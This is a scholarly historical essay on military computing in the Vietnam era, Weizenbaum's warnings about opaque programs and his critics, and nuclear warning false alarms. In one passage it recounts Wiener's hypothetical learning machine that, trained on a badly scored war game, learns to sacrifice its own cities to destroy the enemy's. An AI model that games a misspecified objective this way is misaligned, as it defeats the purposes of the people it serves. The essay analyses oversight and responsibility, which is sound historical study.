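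The equipment also spread beyond its first purpose. American ground forces in Vietnam adopted sensors that soldiers placed by hand. In May 1969 John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told a Senate committee that the same devices could detect enemy tanks in the forests of Europe. The office that had developed the barrier was due to close, but in 1971 its director told a House committee that it had a new, worldwide mission. Members of its scientific advisory committee had persuaded Foster to keep it going, and three of the six the director named were on a published list of Jason members. Representative Jamie Whitten objected that the agency had outlived its task, complaining, "Now the world is your playground." But having the sensors did not commit the United States to another war, and the European use Foster described was defence against an invasion.

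### The critics of automated war

The Berkeley scientists, members of Scientists and Engineers for Social and Political Action, blamed Jason for prolonging the war. Their argument concerned American politics more than the feelings of people at screens. By 1971 the American public wanted the troops home, and a military journal had described the army in Vietnam as close to collapse. Generals who had doubted the sensors now had a use for them, because machines could keep watch and aircraft could do the shooting as soldiers left. According to Brown and colleagues, the system "made possible the policy of minimizing American casualties" while the destruction of Indochina went on. With fewer Americans dying, President Richard Nixon could keep fighting until he got the peace terms he wanted.

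They supported this with a count of civilians killed, wounded or made refugees, which came to about 95,000 a month under Johnson, from 1964 to 1968, and 130,000 a month under Nixon, up to August 1971. If the count is right, the war became worse for civilians after American withdrawals began. The count does not show why, because it combines refugees with the dead and wounded, and includes ground fighting and every kind of air attack, most of which had nothing to do with sensors.

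Westmoreland presented sparing American soldiers as the machines' chief merit. In October 1969, by then the Army's chief of staff, he predicted battlefields on which computers would help locate, track and target the enemy almost instantly, so that the army would need fewer men to hold an opponent in place. Technology was saving manpower in war as it did in factories, he said, and the public would welcome anything that could "replace wherever possible the man with the machine". This is a serious argument for a commander responsible for conscripts, but it leaves open whether a government that has to risk fewer soldiers would be more willing to widen a war.

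The Jason scientists defended themselves. Sidney Drell of Stanford argued that government needed critics on the inside as well as the outside. Goldberger thought the Pentagon should have the best technical advice and someone to oppose its more absurd projects, though he also called the scientists' influence "a one percent effect". Harold Lewis, chairman in 1972, refused to confirm the list of members, citing anonymous telephone calls that had threatened the lives of a scientist's children. He told the Berkeley group that it was hindering progress towards peace. According to the booklet, Charles Townes, whose research led to the laser, considered laser-guided bombs humane because they hit the target instead of scattering over the countryside. But Townes protested that nearly every sentence in its account of him contained a substantial error, so it is poor evidence of what he thought.

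Brown and colleagues replied that the insiders argued only about means. Jason had advised against bombing the North because it was not working, and then designed an alternative meant to work better.

Goldberger and his accusers agreed more than either side admitted, since both described a war that the public barely noticed. Goldberger wanted a war so small that newspapers hardly mentioned it, and he thought such a war would fade away. His accusers said Americans had stopped noticing the war because few Americans were dying in it, and they thought the government would keep it going. The bombing of Laos continued for more than three years after the bombing of North Vietnam stopped, which fits their prediction better than his.

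### Numbers from the hamlets

Computers and long-distance communications also affected what officials in Washington believed about the war. Van Creveld calls the harm that centralised command did in Vietnam "information pathologies". According to *We Defend Every Place*, central control made it harder to act effectively and to understand what was happening in the field. Officials claimed, for example, that Igloo White had helped destroy up to 90 percent of the equipment sent down the trail, but the invasion of 1972 made this hard to believe.

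The same communications links also let Washington limit the bombing. The White House seldom approved major targets around Hanoi and Haiphong because it feared a confrontation with the Soviet Union or China. If Johnson had been unable to control the bombing from a distance, he would probably have had to leave more of those decisions to commanders who wanted fewer limits. Officials who wanted more data did not always favour more force. McNamara wanted more data than anyone, but in January 1967 he told a Senate committee that no bombing he could contemplate would significantly reduce the flow of men and supplies to the South.

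McNamara's largest effort to measure the war on the ground was the Hamlet Evaluation System. Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population* traces it to October 1966, when McNamara asked the CIA for a computerised report on security and development in the countryside. A team of three designed the system in two weeks. It was working by the spring of 1967 and ran until 1973.

Each month an American adviser in each of South Vietnam's 235 districts rated every hamlet on 18 points, from E, the worst, to A, the best. Nine points covered guerrilla activity and the forces opposing it, and nine covered administration, health, education and the economy. For farming, fishing and land reform, an E meant that no programme had started, a C that basic programmes were under way and people were interested, and an A that most programmes were well advanced and in demand. Advisers could give an A for security only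 if they found no incidents that month in the village, near the hamlet or on the routes to the village. In Saigon, clerks punched a card for each hamlet, and a machine calculated an average and printed maps with a letter for each hamlet.

The average could hide large differences between hamlets. Suppose E counts as 1 and A as 5. A hamlet with a D on all nine security points and a B on all nine others averages 3, or a C, the same as a hamlet with a C on everything. The first hamlet might have a new school and guerrillas who come every night, but the two would look the same on the map.

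The ratings were also hard to get right. There were 11,355 hamlets, and the average adviser had to rate 48 each month, or more than one a day. Advisers seldom spoke Vietnamese well, so they depended on local officials and interpreters. Belcher notes that their superiors pressed them to show improvement, which gave them a reason to rate generously. The designers knew about some of these problems and hoped that fixed questions would limit both optimism and prejudice. The older system was hardly better, because few commanders read its typed reports, some of which were hundreds of pages long. Belcher concludes that the Johnson administration's wish for a simple measure of progress misled officials and the public about the war. Leaders who think they are winning have less reason to stop, so it is plausible that an inflated average may have helped prolong the fighting. But a government can also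 choose the most hopeful passages from typed reports.

### The false records of the Cambodia bombing

The bombing of Cambodia plainly widened the war, and the official computer records concealed it. In 1969 and 1970, B-52s secretly attacked North Vietnamese and Viet Cong sanctuaries there, although the United States recognised Cambodia as neutral.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* explains how the arrangement worked. Officers briefed each mission as an attack on a target in South Vietnam. After the bombers took off, controllers redirected them to a target in Cambodia. Reports listed the original target, and officers destroyed the records of the real one. A few selected officials learned the truth through separate channels.

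Major Hal Knight, who had supervised radar crews in South Vietnam, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 1973 that he had helped to disguise at least two dozen missions. American Heritage's *Not Frivolous, Mr. Chairman* recounts that a courier from the American headquarters in Saigon brought him the real coordinates by hand. After the flights, false coordinates went into the Pentagon's computers.

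The scheme depended on a courier, paper that could be destroyed and officers who kept quiet. False computer records hid the attacks from people who trusted the official data, but computers did not make the attacks possible, and false entries in a ledger would have hidden them too. However, because the computer record was central, one false entry could mislead everyone who consulted it.

It was also clear who was responsible for the raids, despite the use of computers. One officer's testimony and a signed memorandum exposed what the database had hidden. *This Day In History* reports that the Pentagon acknowledged that Nixon and his defense secretary, Melvin Laird, had authorised the raids. Laird insisted for three weeks that he had never ordered anyone to falsify documents. The committee then released the memorandum, dated 20 November 1969, which TIME's *The World* reported showed that he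 had approved the false reporting.

### Politics, withdrawal and the hamlet score

Most of the war's escalation had other causes. Johnson began the sustained bombing of the North in 1965 and sent about 200,000 troops to the South that year, before either the barrier or the hamlet scores existed. The war had also reached Laos by then. Nixon made the decision to bomb Cambodia, and secrecy shielded it from scrutiny.

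The critics' argument about casualties is harder to settle, because the United States was also withdrawing troops and keeping its bombing of Laos secret. American troop numbers peaked at more than half a million in 1969 and fell until the last forces left in 1973. Those withdrawals would have reduced American deaths with or without sensors. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, observe that bombing was especially important in Vietnam because sending ground troops was unpopular, and most of that bombing needed no sensors. Secrecy also kept the air war out of domestic politics, because few voters could object to a campaign they had not heard of, however many airmen died in it. Nixon did not publicly acknowledge American military involvement in Laos until March 1970, more than five years after the first attacks on the trail. To establish that computers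 removed a restraint at home, the critics would have had to show that Nixon would have bombed less, or stopped sooner, if he had made the same withdrawals with ordinary aircraft alone, and they did not.

There is firmer evidence that a computer affected which places the Air Force bombed. From 1969 the military tested a revised hamlet rating, in which a program combined the answers to 169 questions into a score from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure). The computer rounded the score to a whole number before printing it. Air Force planners considered this score, along with factors such as enemy movements and the position of friendly troops, when they assigned the week's planned missions.

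Rounding meant that a hamlet scoring 2.49 appeared on the printout as a 2 and one scoring 2.51 as a 3, although the two were almost the same. Dell and Querubin used this as something close to an experiment, comparing hamlets just below and just above the cutoffs. The two groups had been similar before the military circulated the scores, but afterward aircraft were significantly more likely to bomb the hamlets just below. The effect did not appear during the 1969 trial, when the computer calculated scores but the military did not circulate them, so the printed number itself seems to have influenced the planners.

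The bombing also made these places less secure. Dell and Querubin estimate that an average amount of bombing, compared with none, raised the chance that a village had a guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points (about 38 percent of villages had one overall) and the chance of an attack by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, by 9 points. Those changes lowered the hamlet's next quarterly score, which made further bombing more likely, so a rounding error could lead to repeated bombing of the same hamlet.

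Bombing escalated in these hamlets, and a computer's output helped to cause it. It is less clear that the war as a whole became more violent as a result. The study compares hamlets with one another, so it shows where the bombs fell but not how many the Air Force would have dropped without the score. If planners had a fixed number of missions each week, every extra strike on a hamlet just below a cutoff meant one fewer elsewhere.

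## Joseph Weizenbaum's warning and his critics, 1972 to 1976

Weizenbaum, who had fled Nazi Germany with his parents at 13 and had taught at MIT since 1963, came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he published in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's typed sentences into questions. *The Limits of Computation*, a scholarly article on his work, describes his surprise at how quickly people confided in the program as if it were a person. By 1972 he believed that most of the harm computers could do came from abilities that people wrongly attributed to them.

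Weizenbaum (1972) discussed military computing in only a few paragraphs of *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, an article in *Science*. He spent most of the article arguing against the idea that human beings are merely machines. He thought the press had exaggerated the computer's direct effects, and that its side effects on how people think and make decisions would matter much more. Military systems were his main example of those side effects.

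### Programs without a theory

Weizenbaum began his argument with two programs he respected. Dendral, developed at Stanford, worked out the structure of chemical compounds, and Mathlab did advanced mathematics. Both were based on theories that a user could look up. A mathematician who thought Mathlab had given a wrong answer, and had ruled out a programming error, was disagreeing with a particular piece of mathematics and could debate it with other mathematicians.

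Weizenbaum thought that many of the programs that governments and armed forces relied on had no theoretical basis, and that programmers had strung techniques together until the result seemed to work. Suppose a program ranks villages as bombing targets. One programmer adds points for any village within a mile of a road, because the officers testing the program then find its rankings more sensible. A year later a colleague takes points away in the rainy season, when fewer trucks move. Someone else doubles the weight of informers' reports in one province. Each change may have had a good reason, but no theory of guerrilla warfare connects them, so an officer who thinks a village is too high on the list can dispute only the ranking itself.

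Weizenbaum said he had in mind the target-selection systems used in Vietnam and the war games used in the Pentagon. Teams had often spent years building such systems, and by the time anyone used them, most of the programmers had left or moved to other work. No individual or small group could then understand a whole system. As a result, officials were making decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly. Nobody could safely change the rules either, because substantially changing a program that no one understands will probably break it.

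Weizenbaum's evidence for this resistance to change came from ordinary computing, where people disliked the operating systems of some large computers but could neither change them much nor do without them. He offered no evidence about the military systems, and did not name a targeting program, describe its rules or cite anyone who had used one.

The documented systems from Vietnam fit his description only in part. The analysts at Nakhon Phanom understood the calculations they relied on. The hamlet scores fit it better, because probably no one intended rounding to affect which hamlets aircraft bombed. But the rule could still be understood, since Dell and Querubin were able to reconstruct its effects decades later. The system could also be changed, since the military introduced a new way of calculating the ratings in the middle of the war.

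### Wiener's learning machine and Samuel's reply

Weizenbaum credited Norbert Wiener with foreseeing the problem. Wiener's main example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) was programs that played checkers. The simplest game-playing program scores every possible move, using fixed weights for factors such as the pieces it would win, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also reviews the record of earlier games and adjusts the weights to fit the games that were won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could clearly outplay the person who had written it.

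The machine in Wiener's imagined push-button war would be a learning program of this kind. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, because the number needed to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, whose designers would define winning through their scoring rules. If they awarded ten points for each enemy city destroyed and forgot to subtract points for losing their own, the program would learn to sacrifice their cities to destroy the enemy's.

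A switch to turn the machine off would not be enough protection. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot feel where his legs are. An operator likewise has to know that something is going wrong while he can still stop it, and he may not find out in time if the machine processes data faster than he can follow.

Weizenbaum quoted Wiener's conclusion that human criticism of machines may be "ineffective until long after it is relevant", but he gave a different reason for it. Wiener worried about machines that were fast and could learn, and Weizenbaum about programs so large and old that nobody remembered how they worked. Air Force planners used the hamlet scores to plan a week's missions, so they had time to question a score. If Weizenbaum was right, they might still have found nobody who could explain it.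 When a warning computer leaves a president only a few minutes to respond, criticism may come too late, as Wiener feared, even if the programmers have documented every line.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine had no will and, unless it malfunctioned, produced only what someone had put into it. Any intentions it seemed to have, he said, were the programmer's own or followed from them by rules the programmer had specified.

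Wiener could have accepted most of this without giving up his warning, because a programmer can be the source of everything a program does and still not foresee it. Wiener retold the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broom nearly drowns the boy because it keeps carrying water as he told it to. Samuel's rules determined how his program adjusted its weights, but he had to let it play to find out what the weights would be.

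Samuel's reply is more useful on responsibility. If every apparent intention comes from a programmer, someone is always responsible for it. This is much harder to apply to the systems Weizenbaum described than to a checkers program with one author, because those systems had many authors, most of whom had left.

### The bomber pilot and the policy-maker

In 1972, Weizenbaum wrote two sentences about psychological distance. He wrote that in modern war a soldier such as a bomber pilot commonly operates "at an enormous psychological distance from his victims", and that the pilot is not responsible for burned children because he never sees their village, his bombs or the children themselves.

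Neither sentence mentions a computer. An aircraft's height and speed are enough to keep a pilot from seeing whom he hits, as they had in earlier wars. The second sentence is also hard to take literally. A man who posts a bomb is responsible for harming whoever opens the parcel, although he never sees that person. Later in the same article, Weizenbaum wrote that the computer scientist, "like everyone else", is responsible for his actions and their consequences, and "everyone else" must include pilots. He probably meant, with some bitterness, that the pilot does not feel responsible. This may be true of some pilots, but Weizenbaum did not cite any.

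He then called the effect on policy-makers "even more insidious". Here he did have computers in mind, particularly computer games that simulated war, diplomacy and business. He complained that officials had handed their decisions to a technology they did not understand, while still believing that they were asking and answering the questions themselves. He did not complain that they felt too little for the victims. He wrote that responsibility had "altogether evaporated".

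Weizenbaum compared the policy-maker, who cannot see the reasoning behind the advice, to the pilot, who cannot see the village. A general who knew the village well and grieved for its people would still be in the position Weizenbaum described if he could not find out why a program had listed it as a target.

Weizenbaum recalled that his father used to invoke the highest authority by saying "it is written". Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author, work out what the author valued, and agree or disagree. He argued that the Pentagon's systems had no author in this sense, so people had no basis for challenging them.

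Weizenbaum was more exact about distance four years later, when he replied to John McCarthy, a founder of AI research who worked at Stanford. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that a surgeon needs some psychological distance from the patient to cut into living flesh, but he objected to distance that lasts after the operation. He claimed, without evidence, that many surgeons eventually see everyone, including themselves, as objects. By this standard, a pilot might need to be detached during an attack, but it would be harmful if he never again thought of the people below as people.

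### Who connected computers with readiness to fight

In 1972 Weizenbaum warned that a computer might start a war by accident. On 11 September 1971 a programming error had destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at the same time. He wrote that a similar error in a military command system could launch a fleet of nuclear missiles. He added that only censorship kept the public from knowing how many such events had already occurred with other weapons. This claim cannot be checked, because it assumes that some had occurred and attributes the lack of reports to censorship.

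Weizenbaum did not claim that computers make leaders readier to fight. That conclusion follows from his argument only if officials use more force when they do not feel answerable for it, and if the programs they rely on tend to recommend force. A program whose output no one can challenge might instead recommend staying out of a war, and a government that always followed such advice would fight less.

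In the same year, Brown and colleagues went further and argued that automation helped Nixon continue the war because it kept American casualties down. Their explanation depended on what American voters would tolerate, and it would hold even if every official in Washington fully understood the computers and felt responsible for the results.

Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford, came closer to Weizenbaum's own terms in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*. Weizenbaum had developed his argument in that book, published in 1976. Lederberg warned against giving up responsibility for moral decisions, whether through "lazy delegation to machines" or through superstitious deference to abstractions, and wrote that doing so could "once again ignite the holocaust". He gave this link between lost responsibility and mass killing one sentence and offered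 no evidence for it.

In *Weizenbaum book*, an email to McCarthy in March 1976, Lederberg first wrote that people who "deify the machines" deserved the human sacrifices that might follow. He recalled that September, in *Weizenbaum book reviews*, that Weizenbaum had pointed out an unintended meaning in one of his sentences, apparently this one, and that he had changed it. The new version was an improvement, because the people who put too much faith in a targeting program seldom live where the bombs fall.

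### Deciding and choosing

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. A computer can decide by calculating which option best satisfies the rules and goals it is given, but choosing also involves judgement about the goals. He used the term "instrumental reason" for thinking that looks only for the best means to a given end, and he objected to its spread into questions that required judgement.

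Weizenbaum's warning did not assume that computers would remain stupid. In his response to McCarthy, he quoted a passage from his book in which he saw no way to set a limit on a computer's intelligence. But he argued that a computer would acquire its knowledge through experiences different from a person's, so its intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs. He granted that computers could make judicial decisions and might sometimes get them right. But in a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he wrote that they "ought not be given such tasks" because they would always reach the answer on "bases no human being should be willing to accept".

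Weizenbaum's objection to machine judgement goes further than the argument of 1972, because it would remain even if everyone understood the program. Better programs could resolve the earlier complaint that nobody understood the military's systems, and Weizenbaum wrote that even a huge system can be comprehensible if it is a model of a robust theory.

It is also harder to defend. Suppose an air force kills 10 civilians a month when it follows a program's advice and 30 when it relies on its officers alone. Weizenbaum would have to explain why the basis of the decision matters more than 20 lives a month. Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, raised a more general form of this difficulty in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He observed that, taken to an extreme, Weizenbaum's view would make the worst human decision-makers better qualified than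 the best programs could ever be.

The Vietnam examples in the book concern habits of thought as much as computers. Weizenbaum quoted the political philosopher Hannah Arendt on the makers of American policy, who "did not judge; they calculated". People can calculate in this way without a computer, and Weizenbaum thought computers had merely strengthened existing pressures towards a mechanical view of human beings.

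Weizenbaum discussed the Jason scientists as a case of instrumental reason. In his account, as summarised in a University of St Andrews lecture outline titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, they wanted to stop the carpet bombing but did not oppose it on moral grounds, and suggested widespread use of landmines instead. Brown and colleagues had made nearly the same complaint in 1972. The scientists' mistake, if it was one, did not come from relying on a computer program.

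Weizenbaum also cited the false records of the Cambodia bombing. By his account, senior officials believed them because they came from the Pentagon's computers. The case illustrates misplaced trust in a machine well, but it is a poor example of responsibility disappearing, because the Senate committee could establish who had approved the false reports.

### The replies from Stanford

Much of the early discussion of the book was about its tone and its attack on AI research. Benjamin Kuipers, who was at MIT's AI laboratory, thought that "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" obscured some important concerns (*Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, 1976). Two of the Stanford reviewers, Buchanan and Lederberg, had worked on Dendral, one of Weizenbaum's examples.

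McCarthy thought Weizenbaum was blaming reason for other people's mistakes. He argued in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) that if the Defense Department put wrong assumptions into a program and got wrong answers, critics should attack the assumptions. This works well when the assumptions are visible. For example, anyone who knew how the Seventh Air Force had estimated enemy deaths in Laos could ask why it assumed that 5 percent of the soldiers had died rather than 2 or 10 percent.

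But McCarthy added that the wrong assumptions might be "worse yet built into the program", the case that worried Weizenbaum. In the invented program that ranks villages, the extra weight for informers' reports could be one line among thousands. A critic might suspect that the rankings in that province were wrong and still not find the line, especially if the person who wrote it had left.

The two men also disagreed about the Pentagon. Weizenbaum thought the Department of Defense was bad on the whole, and he put "Defense" in quotation marks. McCarthy believed that scientists' estrangement from defence had harmed the country and would harm it more. He challenged Weizenbaum to a debate but hoped to leave out whether the department was good or bad.

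McCarthy's proposed topics included computer psychiatry, compulsive programmers and the morality of Pentagon-funded speech-recognition research. Weizenbaum had written that the Pentagon saw this research as a long step "toward a fully automated battlefield". McCarthy did not list target selection or war games, so he said little in his reply about Weizenbaum's claim that military officials had given up responsibility for their decisions.

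Buchanan replied that a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. He added that a program is less dangerous, whoever uses it, if it can show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions and methods. He admitted that programs were hard to understand and that managers had given up some responsibility to technology, but he thought people could correct both problems.

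The officers who ran Commando Bolt came close to Buchanan's standard, because they could check a doubtful signal before acting on it. The standard is harder to meet when an organisation depends on a program. Weizenbaum had argued that such programs become indispensable while their users stop understanding them. An officer who relies on one can reject a single recommendation, but he may have no other way to produce the next day's target list.

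Buchanan also doubted that conscience was a sufficient safeguard. Weizenbaum wanted scientists to refuse work when an inner voice told them it was wrong. Buchanan replied that we do not know what another person's conscience tells him, so we need not feel safer because he has consulted it.

Lederberg thought people might have to use programs they did not understand. Some problems seemed too complex for a program that people had written out in full, but a program that grew beyond its original design might solve them. He regarded such a program as an experiment, "to be validated only by experience", and did not want anyone to trust it merely because its designers were clever.

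An air force can apply Lederberg's test without reading the program. Planners could record which villages it recommended and compare the recommendations with what soldiers later found there. But they would have to act on the results, which the Air Force had failed to do when its own photographs cast doubt on the truck counts. The test would not work for a program that advises on nuclear war because, as Wiener had pointed out, nobody could survive enough nuclear wars to validate it.

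Lederberg had two other objections. The first was that early enthusiasts had wrongly predicted that computers might take over much of military command and control. The abdication Weizenbaum feared is still possible, since officials can defer to a program that is not good enough to deserve it. Lederberg also doubted that seeing people as machines led to cruelty. The worst tyrannies he could find in history, including Nazism, had believed in a special life force and had claimed a greater share of it for their own people or creed. This is a fair objection to the idea that mass killing requires a mechanical view of human beings, though such a view might still make killing easier in other circumstances.

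### Whether responsibility can evaporate

Suppose the village-ranking program puts a village near the top of its list, aircraft bomb the village, and soldiers later find that no guerrillas had been there. Nobody can explain the ranking. An inquiry can still find out who approved the attack, what else he knew about the village, and who decided to rely on a program that nobody could explain. If the official who made that decision could have insisted on an explanation or a test and did not, his ignorance is a weak excuse.

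Weizenbaum told computer scientists that they could and must decide which work to do, and he called "if I don't do it, someone else will" a thoroughly immoral position. This appeal depends on people being responsible for the results of their work, so his claim that responsibility had evaporated may have meant that people had stopped accepting it, or that others had stopped holding them to it. Those are claims about how officials behave, and he would have needed evidence from officials to establish them.

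Weizenbaum was also too quick to conclude that people have no basis for challenging an output that has no author. An officer who knows that refugees live in a village can object to bombing it, whether a person or a program proposed the strike. But he needs information that does not come from the program. Such information was scarce in southern Laos, where Americans could seldom go and look, so a computer's report was hard to dispute.

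The lack of an explanation makes it harder to assign blame. The program may have contained a bad rule that its makers should have noticed, in which case someone was negligent. Or a reasonable rule may have failed in an unusual case, and perhaps nobody was at fault. Investigators who cannot understand the program may be unable to tell which happened. The programmers may truthfully say that they wrote only small parts of it, and the officer who approved the attack may truthfully say that earlier lists had been sound.

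Secrecy and divided work can have the same effect without a computer, as they did for a time in the bombing of Cambodia, but witnesses and documents can eventually undo it. If nobody understands the program, investigators might have every document and witness and still not know why it selected the village.

Buchanan asked how a program could give a manager enough information "that he can accept responsibility for its output". In asking this he conceded part of Weizenbaum's case, because the question implies that a manager without that information cannot accept full responsibility. In September 1976 Weizenbaum told Buchanan that the review was deep enough that he would need to think considerably before replying, and that he did not expect to find the time.

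## Nuclear warning computers and the fear of accidental war, 1979 to 1988

In 1972 Weizenbaum gave only a few lines to the danger that a programming error might launch nuclear missiles. This danger became a central worry for critics after American warning computers several times displayed false Soviet attacks in 1979 and 1980. The officers at the screens had to recognise the error within minutes, because otherwise one side might start a war that neither government wanted. How much they felt for the people they might kill made little difference to this risk.

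### Half an hour from launch to impact

Missiles in silos stay in one place, so an enemy with accurate weapons might destroy them before their owner could fire them. Launch on warning is the strategy of firing back as soon as sensors show that enemy missiles are coming, before their warheads explode. The alternative is to retaliate only after confirming that the attack has happened. Launch on warning is almost as old an idea as the missiles themselves. In 1959, White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner pointed out that early detection would give the United States time to fire its missiles before it lost them, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents.

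The strategy became more attractive as missiles improved. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, gives the accuracy of the old American Titan II as 1,300 metres and that of the newer Minuteman III as 280 metres. Soviet missiles had improved similarly. Submarines at sea were not at risk, but American doctrine required the land-based missiles to be able to retaliate too, and the Soviet Union kept a larger share of its warheads on land.

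A missile took about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States. Satellites could detect the heat of its engine within seconds, and computers could process their data within minutes. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could confirm the attack about 15 minutes after launch. Officers then had to assess the evidence and reach the president. Robert Gates, a White House aide at the time and later director of the CIA, said the president had three to seven minutes to decide. If the president waited for the radars and then took seven minutes, only eight would remain for everything else, including sending the order and getting the missiles out of their silos. Acting on the satellite data alone would save time, but without independent confirmation from the radars.

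Other missiles left even less time. A radar system of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes' warning of a launch from a submarine off the American coast. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach their Soviet targets in 12 minutes or less.

American officials would not say whether they planned to launch on warning. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) told Congress that the option was useful because the enemy could not rule it out. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, testified that American forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning". One citizen sued the Secretary of Defense, arguing that the policy unlawfully handed the president's powers to subordinates because the president would have no time to decide.

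### The alarms at NORAD

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) collected the warnings inside a mountain in Colorado. On 5 October 1960, its computers had falsely indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty, because a new radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon. Nobody had thought of the moon when specifying what the system should do.

In the autumn of 1979, a warning system reported a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* recounts that Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". He could have put the president on the line at once, but only with data too uncertain for a confident decision.

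The first of the two famous alarms followed on 9 November. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. The staff had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but their superiors had refused for lack of money.

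The false attack also appeared on screens at SAC headquarters and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Jimmy Carter why the response went no further, in a memorandum that Odom forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the evidence was inconsistent. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites showed no launches, though both systems were working. Senior duty officers conferred and dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. Brown added that no American nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert.

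Other accounts are less reassuring. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. The National Security Archive, in a later release of documents, reports that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. This is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes, or with NORAD officers' statement to Senator Gary Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. Brown and those officers had an interest in reassuring the people they briefed, so the exact timing remains doubtful.

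On 3 June 1980, at 1:26 a.m., SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of them. The screens cleared, then showed missiles coming from the Soviet Union itself. Soon the Pentagon's display showed submarine missiles too. SAC's duty controller sent the crews of about 100 B-52 bombers to start their engines. The senior officers at the three command posts conferred and found that their screens showed different data, with no logical pattern. They cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds. After officers had judged the warning false, an airborne command post in Hawaii still took off and stayed in the air for several hours.

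The probable cause was a 46-cent chip in a computer that passed warnings from NORAD to the other posts. To test the lines, this computer constantly sent messages in the same form as an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, other digits replaced some of the zeros, so 000 might arrive as 002 or 200. Borning was struck that these messages carried none of the standard error checks. A very simple check would be to send the sum of the digits with each message. If 002 arrived with a sum of 0, the mismatch would reveal the error.

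NORAD left the equipment running to see whether the error would recur, and on 6 June it did. SAC crews started their engines again, though the duty officers did not hold another full conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Brown told Carter in July that engineers could not make the suspect chip fail again, and Carter marked the sentence with an exclamation point.

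In the best-known story about these alarms, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when a third call told him that other sensors showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980. The June alarm came in the middle of the night, which favours the later date. Gates published the story in 1996 from what Brzezinski had told him, so its details are not certain.

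### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Soviet warning computers had failed in the same way, but Borning could not find this out when he wrote. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new satellite system signalled the launch of one American missile, and then of four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Soviet investigators later concluded that the system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of missile engines.

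Petrov could not confirm this at the time. In interviews years later, he said that a real American attack was unlikely to begin with just five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that the ground radars showed nothing. He also admitted to guessing. Relations were very tense that month because Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. Petrov did not control any missiles. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe the report and Soviet leaders would have had to order a launch. Nobody knows whether they would have.

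During the 1980s the Soviet Union also built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, for use if an American strike killed its leaders. Under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and the loss of all contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could send up rockets that would transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles. Blair was uneasy that so few people could give the order with so much automation. But the system may have eased the pressure to launch on warning, because leaders who trust that their side can retaliate after their deaths have less reason to act on a doubtful alarm.

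### Did the safeguards work?

Brown saw the November alarm as a success for the system's design, which "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". Borning agreed that the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles. People judged the warnings, the procedures gave them time to do so, and NORAD required confirmation from a second, independent kind of sensor, which was very unlikely to give the same false alarm at the same time. After the June alarms the Pentagon approved the separate test computer and added special alarms so that officers could check a warning message when it arrived.

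This defence holds for the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, but they all came when no crisis gave officers a reason to expect an attack. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that the officers might have reacted more strongly if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the alarm or if relations had been worse. Borning gave an example from 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea, and each report made the others more believable. The jets were actually swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on exercise.

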